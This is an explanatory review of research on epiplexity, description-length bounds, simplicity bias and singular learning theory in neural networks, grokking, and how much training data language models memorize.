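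In the proof, the data consist of a random string x of m bits followed by F_K(x), which is about 4m bits long. The m-bit key K is the same in every draw. A program that stores the key needs about m bits for itself and m bits to encode x, and it predicts F_K(x) perfectly. If the key is chosen at random, any one program written without knowledge of it has a probability of at most about 2ε of doing as well. There are at most 2^(s+1) programs of up to s bits, so the probability that any of them succeeds is at most about 2^(s+2)·ε. When this is below 1, for at least one key none of them succeeds, so the best program for that key is longer than s bits.

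The usual assumption only makes ε smaller than one over any power of m, which allows s to be about log₂ m. For a string of a million bits, m is about 200,000, so the proof guarantees roughly 18 bits of epiplexity, although the program that stores the key is about 200,000 bits long. Under a stronger assumption, such as ε = 2^(−m/10), the same argument would rule out every program shorter than about 20,000 bits. The proof also does not identify a key that works.

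Nearly all the structure in this example is a random key. The learner has to store it, just as an astronomer has to store the starting position of Mars. High epiplexity therefore does not show that a learner has found a general law.

### Measuring the area under a loss curve

Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks because nobody can search through every program that runs within the time limit. They measure a network's description length by how much information it takes to reproduce the network's training. Counting the bits in the weights would greatly overestimate that length, especially for a large network trained on little data.

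Their first method is prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token (a small unit of data, such as a character) using the network's own probabilities, which takes log₂ 1/P₀(Z₀) bits, where Z₀ is the token. Both then train their networks on that token and move on to the next. By the end, the receiver has all the training data and an exact copy of the trained network. To estimate the network's share of the message, they subtract the bits that the finished network P_M would need for the same tokens:

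|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)].

This is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss, on a graph of loss against tokens seen. The table uses invented figures for three data sets of a million tokens, with an untrained network that needs 8 bits per token.

| Data | Average loss during training | Final loss | Estimated epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
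| Random tokens | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 | 8,000,000 bits |
| One phrase, repeated | 0.001 bits | 0 | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| Ordinary text | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 2,000,000 bits |

Each token's loss is recorded before the network trains on it, so memorizing earlier tokens lowers the loss curve only if it helps predict new ones. This no longer holds if training repeats the same data, because the network can then lower its loss by recalling tokens it has already seen, and the estimate would include this reduction as structure.

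The method is not rigorous even with a single pass. Each of the two sums is an upper limit on a true description length, but the difference between two upper limits is not an upper limit. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it may take too long to run.

### Coding a student's lessons

Requential coding avoids both problems by giving an explicit program for the network. A teacher network trains on the real data and, at each step, generates synthetic tokens to train a student network. The receiver needs those tokens to reproduce the student's training.

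Sending them is cheap because the student does not need any particular token, only a random sample from the teacher's distribution. A technique called relative entropy coding can send such a sample in about

KL = Σ P_teacher(z) log₂ [P_teacher(z) / P_student(z)]

bits, plus a small overhead, where the sum runs over all possible tokens z. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If both networks treat the next token as a fair coin flip, it is zero, however unpredictable the flip. If the teacher gives a 1 a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, it is about 0.53 bits. Adding up the divergence over the whole of training gives the length of the student's code. To keep the total low, Finzi and colleagues pause the teacher whenever it gets too far ahead.

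The receiver rebuilds the student by replaying its training, so the computing budget has to cover that training as well as the final predictions. For both prequential and requential coding, the team trains networks of many sizes and picks the one with the shortest total code for each budget. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, but the two usually rank data sets in a similar order. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long as prequential coding.

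Neither method gives a firm limit on the true epiplexity. The shortest code found so far is an upper limit on the total of structure and noise, but a model with a shorter total could have a longer or shorter program. Suhas Kotha's blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* calls even requential coding a plausibly better set of heuristics.

### Three automata with equally short rules

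Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on data with a known source. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton, given the starting row, and measured structure and noise for 100 million tokens of output under each of three rules.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Maximal | Almost none |
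| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

All three rules have equally short descriptions and take the same amount of computation to run. The loss quickly fell to its minimum under rule 15 and did not fall at all under rule 30. Only the networks trained on rule 54 kept learning more as their computing budgets grew.

A second experiment with rule 54 showed a limit to this growth. One kind of network predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while another wrote out 16 rows, each four steps after the last. At small budgets the direct network had the shorter total code, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget the step-by-step network did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that network had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. Networks that wrote out 2, 4 or 8 rows did not have this advantage.

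A large part of the structure measured at one compute budget can therefore consist of shortcuts that a learner with more computing power would not need. Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be uncommon in natural data at realistic budgets, since simulating the world from the laws of physics takes far too much computation. In Kotha's example from mathematics, a short program can generate every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts by checking every possible string. A learner without time for that search needs a longer program containing the patterns that proofs use most often.

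Predicting data can also require a method that the program generating it never uses. In another experiment, a program generated a sequence of 512 symbols, using a random table that gave the probability of each of eight symbols coming next, depending on the current one. The networks saw the table with the entries for some symbols missing, and then had to predict the sequence. To do this well, they had to use the entries they were given and estimate the others from the symbols seen so far. The program never had to estimate anything because it had the full table. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all of the entries were missing, so that the networks needed both methods.

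### The same chess games in two orders

The total Shannon entropy of two pieces of data is the same whichever comes first, but the order can affect how well a learner with limited computing power predicts them. If two large primes come before their product, the learner can predict the product with one multiplication. If the product comes first, the learner has to factor it to predict the primes. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any one-way function that permutes the n-bit strings, the total time-bounded entropy is higher when the output comes before the input, by an amount that grows faster than log n.

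Researchers tested how the order of data affects its structure, using games from the chess site Lichess. In one version of the data, each game's moves came before the final board position, which a simple procedure can compute from the moves. In the other, the board came first and the network had to predict the moves that led to it. The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters and trained on about 5 billion tokens. The board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, but the difference disappeared at small compute budgets.

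The team then trained 10-million-parameter networks from each version on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The networks were about equally accurate at solving hard chess puzzles, but the board-first network was significantly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a richer representation of the board. The task format could also explain it, because each judging example starts with a board, as in the board-first training data, whereas the puzzles are sequences of moves. The experiment doesn't show whether the board-first network did better because it had learned more structure or because it had practiced reading boards.

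### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6×10^18 arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although images had the most total information. More than 99 percent of that information was noise, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total for all three.

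For larger data sets they used published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. If the part of the loss that depends on data falls as (D₀/D)^β after D tokens, the prequential estimate for a data set of N tokens with unlimited computing power approaches

S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · N^(1−β).

These laws measure loss in nats, so multiplying the result by 1.44 converts it to bits. For text, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion, so a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, about 3 percent of their total information. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, β is 0.399 and D₀ is 1.95 million, so a trillion tokens contain about 5 billion bits of structure, or 0.15 percent of the total.

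These figures depend on how the data are encoded. The estimate for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32 images nearly triples when the images are encoded with a learned vocabulary of image codes instead of individual pixels. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) applies the measure to markets and formally analyzes this dependence on representation. It also proves that two sources with equal entropy can have different epiplexity.

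### Does more structure help with new tasks?

A network that has learned a lot of structure may be able to reuse parts of it on tasks it was not trained for. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this explains why training on text carries over to more tasks than training on images. They also warn that epiplexity measures only how much a network has learned, which may be irrelevant to a given task. Besides the chess result, their evidence came from an existing method called Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), which favours types of text on which the loss is falling fastest. Although ADO was not designed to raise epiplexity, it produced higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling and better results on new tasks.

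In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), two of whom co-wrote the original paper, call the link "largely untested". They trained separate networks of 124 million parameters on the five largest parts of the Pile, a text collection whose parts include Wikipedia and the code site GitHub, then tested them on seven tasks without further training. They left out the smaller parts because these would have needed several passes. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy, while the overall size of the networks' weights had no correlation with it. With only five data points, the usual 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.99. The five sources also differ in subject and style, so some may simply resemble the test questions more than others.

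The team's selection method, EpiSelect, is a more direct test because it is designed to raise epiplexity. During training, it fits a curve to the loss on each source, predicts which sources will add the most epiplexity, and samples more from those. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks for networks trained on 15 billion tokens from a collection of 30 sources.

| Selection method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
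|---|---|---|
| No selection | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

For the smaller network, the gap between EpiSelect and ADO is well within the variation between training runs. For the larger one, the gain of half a percentage point exceeds that variation, though it is based on three runs of each method. Su and colleagues had first tried the Pile, where choosing a good source mattered more than mixing sources cleverly. A network trained only on web pages, the largest source, did better there than one trained with ADO.

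In another experiment, one copy of the language model GPT-2 generated text to train a second copy. The generator's reward was how much each new batch lowered the learner's loss on all the text generated so far, which approximates the gain in epiplexity. Simpler rewards failed. When the generator was rewarded for predictable text, 47 percent of its four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 3 percent in real text. When it was rewarded only for the learner's progress on the current batch, its text drifted towards noise.

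After further training on seven language tasks, the learner trained on text from the epiplexity-trained generator averaged 76.7, versus 73.9 for the original GPT-2. But a learner trained on text from an unmodified copy of GPT-2 averaged 76.0, so most of the improvement did not depend on epiplexity. All the learners trained on synthetic text also became worse at predicting real text. Nobody has yet tested either method on large models.

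### Predicting further progress

Measuring epiplexity requires training a network first, but a learner choosing what to study needs to know in advance where its effort will be useful. EpiSelect predicts this by extrapolating loss curves. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study the general problem using the shortest program that prints a string x within r steps. As r grows, this program never gets longer, and each drop in its length is a discovery that needed more computing time.

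Epiplexity is related to logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. The logical depth of a string is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce it. A string of coin flips is shallow because its shortest program just prints it, while the result of a long calculation can be deep. Epiplexity differs from depth in measuring a program's length rather than its running time. The output of a fast pseudorandom generator is also shallow, so depth does not show that a practical learner will find it unpredictable.

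Drops in program length correspond to steep drops in the structure function. If the structure function drops at i model bits, the shortest program gets shorter when the time limit r reaches the Busy Beaver number BB(i), the longest that any i-bit program can run before halting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use this link to address whether a long stretch of apparent memorization will end in another discovery, a question the structure function leaves open. Suppose the last steep drop was at m model bits and the learner has examined the curve up to t bits. For a string drawn from the Solomonoff prior, the probability of a further drop is about 2^(−(t−m)), up to a factor that is a power of the string's length. This probability depends far more on the number of model bits examined since the last drop than on the number or size of earlier drops.

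For the 1,000-bit string with 100 ones, the last steep drop was at 10 bits, after which the total description was 474 bits. If the curve shows nothing new up to 100 bits, the probability of another drop is about 2^(−90), multiplied by some power of 1,000. If another drop does occur, the final description should average about 287 bits, halfway between 100 and 474. These estimates depend on the prior probability of each string. If the prior depends only on a string's length, a further drop is expected to save only about 2 bits. Under a "speed prior", which also penalizes running time, the probability of any further drop is close to zero.

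Herrmann and Schmidhuber report the same trends in experiments with three simple computing systems. The theorems concern running times that no physical learner could reach, since BB(i) grows faster than any computable function. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the speed prior's predictions are extremely pessimistic partly because of these running times, and that expected progress falls less steeply over realistic ones.

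## Why do neural networks that could memorize often learn general rules?

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of numbers called parameters. Training usually starts with random parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the loss on the training examples. A large network has more than enough parameters to store every training label, yet it often predicts well on examples that were not in its training data.

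### Networks trained on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how easily networks memorize. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, once with the real labels and once with random labels. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent when trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

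| Network | Parameters | Real labels, training | Real labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

Guessing would get 10 percent of the 50,000 random training labels right. These labels contain about 166,000 bits, and nothing in the photographs helps predict them, so the networks must have stored them. Training took only slightly longer than on real labels. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network fitted 95 percent of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

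Older theories explained good prediction by the limited range of functions a network can represent. That range is the same for real and random labels, so it cannot explain why the network predicts well only when trained on real ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and lists compression and prior preferences among the things a better explanation could use.

Measures against overfitting don't explain the difference either. Randomly cropping images and penalizing large parameters raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.8 to 89.1 percent, and most networks could still fit random labels with such measures.

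Networks can also learn a rule and memorize exceptions at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes an analysis by the statistician Peter Bartlett and others of how this can work in simpler models. The learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which predicts new cases, and a spiky part, which fits the noise at the training points and has little effect elsewhere.

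This behaviour also occurs outside neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits data with a polynomial of degree 150, penalizing higher powers more heavily. The polynomial can pass through pure noise, but it gives a reasonable curve when the data have a simple pattern.

### A bound based on description length

A standard result, often called an Occam bound, uses the length of the trained model's description instead of the range of functions the network could represent. Suppose the m training examples are independent draws from one source, and the model takes L bits to describe in a self-delimiting code chosen before anyone sees the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

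true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)].

The proof starts with a single model. The probability that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2mε²). We then allow each model a failure probability of δ·2^(−L) and solve for ε, which gives the square root above. The values of 2^(−L) add up to at most 1 over all models, so the probability that the bound fails for at least one model is at most δ.

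The table gives the size of the square root for a million examples and a δ of 0.05.

| Description length in bits | Largest gap between true and training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 |

A table of a million yes-or-no labels takes a million bits and has no training error. The bound limits its true error only to 0.59, which is useless because random guessing has an error of 0.5. For a 10,000-bit rule that also fits every label, the bound is 0.06.

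The bound fails if the examples are not independent. Suppose the million examples are 1,000 pictures, each repeated 1,000 times. A 1,000-bit table fits them all, and the formula would then give an error bound of 2 percent on new pictures, even though the table contains no information about them. Wilson cites versions of the bound adapted to language models, where each token depends on the ones before it.

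In practice, researchers compress the trained network's file and use the compressed size as L. If the network has memorized the random CIFAR-10 labels, its file cannot be compressed much below 166,000 bits, which makes the bound larger than 1. The file of a network trained on the real labels can be compressed much further, so the bound can distinguish the two networks, unlike the older theories.

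Noisy labels cause another difficulty. If 5 percent of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, a network that fits them all must store about 0.286 bits per label, so L grows in proportion to m. The square-root term in the bound then stays above 0.31 however many examples there are. A shorter network that leaves out the flips has a training error of 5 percent and a much better bound, but that bound doesn't apply to the original network.

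Wilson concludes that long-established theory already accounts for these results. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that no theorem they know of links the simplicity of a single model to good prediction without an assumption about the data. The bound depends on the code as well as the model. If someone lists 1,024 enormous tables in advance, each can have a 10-bit name, so they all count as simple under the bound. The bound gives a useful guarantee only if some model with a short name fits the data. Whether such a model exists for real photographs depends on the photographs, and the bound doesn't explain why gradient descent would find it.

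### Simple functions fill more of the parameter space

In 2016 nobody had designed these networks to prefer short descriptions. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry debate one explanation for why the networks might do so anyway. Bushnaq, who proposed it, argues that many more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one.

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each. If a rule works whenever 100 of them have the right values, a random setting produces it with probability 2^(−800). For a memorizing function that needs 300 right values, the probability is 2^(−2,400). Random settings would therefore produce the rule 2^1,600 times as often as the memorizing function.

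*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* makes the same argument about programs. Short programs can be padded in more ways than long ones, so giving equal weight to every program up to some very large length would favour simple predictions almost as strongly as Solomonoff's weights do.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the idea on functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3×10^38) such functions. They drew 100 million random parameter settings and recorded which function each produced. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated with a compression method.

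They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2×10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. The trained networks did much better when the target function was simple. Starting from more widely spread parameters weakens the preference for simple functions. Networks that started this way also fitted the training set perfectly, but they made many more errors on simple targets. All the networks did badly on very complex targets.

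Even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to favor simple functions overall, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Unless the probability of each function also halves with each bit, the complex functions are together more probable than the simple ones.

The experiment is good evidence, though from a very small problem, because it varied the strength of the preference while keeping the same kind of network. Sterkenburg doubts that the theory adds much to this explanation, because any computable method approximates Solomonoff induction for some choice of machine. The preference helps only when the data are simple in the language that suits the network.

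### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the volume of parameter settings that work about equally well. Take a trained network with parameters w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose expected loss is at most ε higher. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(k−1),

where c and k are constants. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Each time ε halves, the volume shrinks by a factor of about 2^λ, so it takes about λ more bits to specify a setting that is good enough.

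Suppose there are two parameters, a and b, and the extra loss is a² + b². The settings with extra loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the extra loss is a² and b has no effect, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Neural networks have many redundant parameters, so their λ can be far smaller.

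*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that some two-part code for n independent examples is only about λ log₂ n bits longer than a code based on the true distribution, apart from smaller terms. The proof assumes that some setting of the network's parameters matches the true distribution exactly. For a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so a network with a million parameters would need about 10 million extra bits if λ were d/2, or 500,000, but only about 20,000 if λ were 1,000.

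They also estimated λ for the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training. At each point they rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less rounding, and over much of training the relationship was close to linear, with an R² of at least 0.98. But the estimated λ and the precision the parameters needed both rose during training, so some correlation would be expected. The true λ of such large models is unknown, and the estimates are sensitive to the estimation method's settings.

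### A proposed proof and its gaps

In *Proof idea*, Bushnaq sketches how to turn the comparison with Solomonoff induction into a theorem. The sketch concerns Bayesian learning, which starts with equal weight on every parameter setting and updates those weights on the data. It has six claims:

1. Solomonoff induction still has bounded total error when each program receives an input and gives a probability for the output.
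2. It still works with only programs up to a fixed length, all weighted equally.
3. It still works with limits on time and memory, if some program within those limits predicts the data well.
4. Changing the universal computer adds only the cost of translating between the two.
5. A transformer or recurrent network that repeatedly processes its own output can act as such a limited computer.
6. Bayesian learning on these networks is therefore a limited form of Solomonoff induction.

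Bushnaq called this an early-stage sketch and had not proved every step. He expected to find proofs of the first two claims in existing work and thought the third was doable. For the fifth, the published proofs were less suitable than he had expected, so he built his own construction. It stores programs very inefficiently. With 16-bit parameters and a network 1,000 units wide, each bit of program adds at least tens of thousands of bits to the bound on total error. The follow-up post, *From SLT to AIT*, derives an error bound that also covers inputs unlike the training data.

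A commenter who works on singular learning theory disputed the sixth claim. In Solomonoff induction, Kolmogorov complexity enters through the prior, which adds a fixed amount to the bound on total error. With continuous parameters, the main term is proportional to λ log n, so the prior matters less as n grows, and λ need not be related to program length.

Bushnaq replied that the network's structure creates the relationship. Some parameters can simulate a computer, and others can store its program. A shorter program leaves more storage parameters free, which lowers λ. The two then roughly agreed that program length puts an upper limit on λ, apart from constant factors and an added term for the simulated computer. But λ may be much lower than this limit, because a network may have simpler ways to make the same predictions. So even if the proof is completed, a low λ would not necessarily mean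 that a network has found a short program.

### Gradient descent may not find the simplest function

A more basic objection is that networks do not learn by Bayesian updating. Dmitry and Kaarel, in their discussion with Bushnaq, give the example of parity, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an even or odd number of 1s. The rule is short, and linear algebra can recover the subset from a modest number of examples. But a guess that is wrong about even one member of the subset predicts no better than chance, so gradient descent gets almost no signal about which way to move.

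Dmitry concludes that gradient descent can find only solutions reachable through a series of small improvements. Bushnaq agrees and calls his original account a simplified first approximation. Mingard and colleagues did find that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling reached similar functions with similar probabilities, but only on problems that gradient descent can solve.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that singular learning theory may not describe real networks even if they learn in a Bayesian way. The theory's formulas hold as the number of examples goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. In the worst case, the number of examples needed could grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The post gives the example of a network that learns modular addition, where a different theory predicts the relevant volumes correctly and the exact formula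 for λ does not apply. According to the post, estimates of λ are still useful as measurements. It cites an experiment in which these estimates tracked the description length of networks that had either memorized modular addition or learned the rule.

### Grokking

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. Modular addition is the standard example of grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022.

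In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of such networks throughout training. They trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Each operation has 12,769 possible questions, and they trained the networks on 20 or 30 percent of these and tested them on the rest.

Compressing the parameters directly reveals little, because most of their bits come from the random starting values and the randomness of training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore first simplified each network by rounding its parameters and replacing its matrices with simpler approximations, as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. They then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. This produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than direct compression did.

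When training penalized large parameters, the networks' complexity rose while they memorized the training answers and fell as they began to answer new questions correctly. This happened on all four operations, whether or not training also penalized complexity. Networks trained without any penalty also memorized the answers, but their complexity stayed high and they never learned the rule.

The pattern depends partly on the measure. When the researchers only rounded the parameters, they did not see the rise and fall in networks trained on addition and subtraction with just the penalty on large parameters. The networks also remained too complex for the Occam bound to guarantee anything. With about 2,550 training questions, the bound is below 1 only if the network compresses to less than about 7,400 bits (under a kilobyte).

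Because the penalties push networks towards simpler solutions, these experiments do not show that gradient descent alone would do so. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) notes that other researchers have seen grokking without an explicit penalty. It suggests that grokking happens when training can easily reach complex solutions that fit the data but takes longer to reach simple ones, though it does not claim that this is the only cause.

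More recent work tries to explain the switch with the learning coefficient, λ. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) compares a stored addition table with a rule that represents numbers as waves and adds them by combining their waves. For a modulus p, the table needs about p² numbers and the rule about p, so when p is 113, the table needs about 12,769 numbers and the rule about 113. The paper concludes that the rule has a much lower λ, but it estimates λ by counting the numbers in use, and the true value can be much smaller. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the theory on modular arithmetic and other small problems. Some results matched known scaling laws, but others differed from the theory's predictions.

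### When the simpler solution is wrong

A preference for simple solutions can also lead a network to the wrong rule. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider two solutions, a simple one that is slightly inaccurate and a complex one that is accurate. If the simple solution's loss is higher by Δℓ per example and its learning coefficient is lower by Δλ, Bayesian learning prefers it as long as

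n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ,

where n is the number of examples and smaller terms are ignored. Suppose Δλ is 1,000 and Δℓ is 0.01. The simple solution then wins until there are about 1.4 million examples. If it fails on rarer cases, so that Δℓ is only 0.001, it wins until there are about 17 million.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to training an AI system to follow human values, which involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that gives the right answer in most training cases may be much simpler than the intended behaviour. Training could produce the shortcut even if every example is correct and the intended behaviour fits them best. Compressing a model to run on a phone could make this worse by giving up more accuracy for simplicity.

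The argument is about Bayesian learning, so its relevance to gradient descent needs separate evidence. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression problems. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one, the opposite of the order in grokking. The formula allows both outcomes. In grokking, the rule and the memorized table both fit the training data, so the network can end up with the simpler one. In the regression experiments, memorizing gave a lower training loss, and that advantage grows with n.

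## How much of a trained language model is memorized data?

Zhang and colleagues could be sure that their networks had stored the random labels, but we can't be as sure about what a language model has stored from ordinary text. The model may finish a sentence correctly because it has stored the sentence, or because it has learned enough about English and the subject to work out the ending. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still lists telling the two apart as a research problem, and current measures can give conflicting results for the same passage.

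### Extraction, leaving out and compression

The most common test for memorization is extraction. A researcher gives the model the first part of a passage from its training data and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) use a version of this test that multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each of the passage's next 50 tokens. They count the passage as memorized if the product is at least 0.1 percent. That requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token, which models rarely reach on text they have not memorized.

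Cooper and colleagues ran the test at roughly every tenth character of 200 books, on 14 models with public weights. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could reproduce nearly the whole book from the first few words.

A second measure asks what changes if an example is left out of the training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorization of example i as

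P(correct on i, trained on all the data) − P(correct on i, trained on all the data except i).

In expectation, the average of this score over a data set equals the gap between training and test accuracy. By that rule, Zhang and colleagues' Inception network averaged about 0.14 when trained on real labels and about 0.90 when trained on random ones.

For a language model, this means training several extra models without the passage, which takes a lot of compute. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs only the original model. It divides the probability of the passage's second part, given the first, by an estimate of how probable the second part is in general.

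Leaving one copy of a passage out of the training data reveals little about whether a model memorized it if a thousand other copies remain. Yet models memorize repeated passages most, according to work reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Even removing every exact copy may not be enough, because models can piece a passage together from near-duplicates, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes.

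The third measure compares how well the trained model and a reference model compress a passage. The reference model stands in for a good predictor that has not stored the passage. The number of memorized bits is the reference model's encoding length minus the trained model's, or zero if the difference is negative. The table uses invented figures for three passages of 50 tokens. A passage passes the extraction test if the trained model encodes it in about 10 bits or fewer, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.1 percent.

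| Passage | Bits, reference model | Bits, trained model | Passes extraction test | Memorized bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines from a famous novel | 150 | 5 | yes | 145 |
| Lines from an obscure novel | 150 | 30 | no | 120 |
| The numbers from 1 to 25, with commas | 5 | 5 | yes | 0 |

Extraction misses the obscure novel, although the model has stored four fifths of the information in it. It also classifies the list of numbers as memorized, when any model that can count would complete it. Compression handles both cases correctly, but only with a suitable reference model. A weak reference model makes ordinary knowledge of English look like memorization, and one trained on the same novels hides the memorization.

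### Measuring capacity with random strings

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses compression to divide what a model knows about its data into unintended memorization, which is information about the particular data set, and generalization, which is information about the process that generated it. Suppose the lines from the famous novel would take 550 bits to encode without any knowledge of language. If general knowledge of language saves 400 bits, that is generalization. If the model's knowledge of these particular lines saves another 145, that is unintended memorization, and the remaining 5 bits are information the model lacks.

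To measure how much a model can store, they trained models on random tokens, which rules out generalization. Nothing about one random string helps predict another, so every bit a model saves in encoding the strings must come from storage. As the data set grows, the total number of stored bits rises and then levels off at the model's capacity. For GPT-style models, this was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision added only about 9 percent.

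At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Finzi and colleagues' estimates for text imply about 3 bits of information per token. The model could therefore store about 1.2 billion tokens, or 12,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each, if it stored nothing else. Those tokens would be about 0.12 percent of a trillion-token training set.

A model can memorize little of its training data on average and still store a few works perfectly. If the same capacity per parameter holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, a novel of 100,000 tokens would take up about a millionth of the model's total capacity.

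Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text, using data sets of increasing size. Unintended memorization grew until it filled the model's capacity. With still more data, it fell and the models began to generalize. A plausible reason is that a full model can reduce its loss further only by replacing stored passages with patterns that many passages share. The first version of the paper called this change "grokking", but the abstract of the later conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, doesn't use the word. Grokking usually means a change that comes with longer training on the same data set.

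Researchers trained hundreds of models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted formulas that predict how well membership inference works from a model's capacity and the amount of training data. Membership inference means working out whether a given text was in the training data.

### How firm is the figure of 3.6 bits?

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-string test on a model with 2.2 million parameters and found 3.95 bits per parameter at 32-bit precision, close to the original 3.83. The result was 3.04 bits after 16,000 training steps and was still rising slowly at 256,000.

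The figure differs for other kinds of data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter when small transformers memorized random labels. All these figures measure what the models stored during training, so the true limits may be higher.

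Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They tuned the training settings carefully and showed the network each fact up to 40,000 times. The minimum width at which a network learned all the facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the less efficient scaling in earlier studies to short training and limited tuning.

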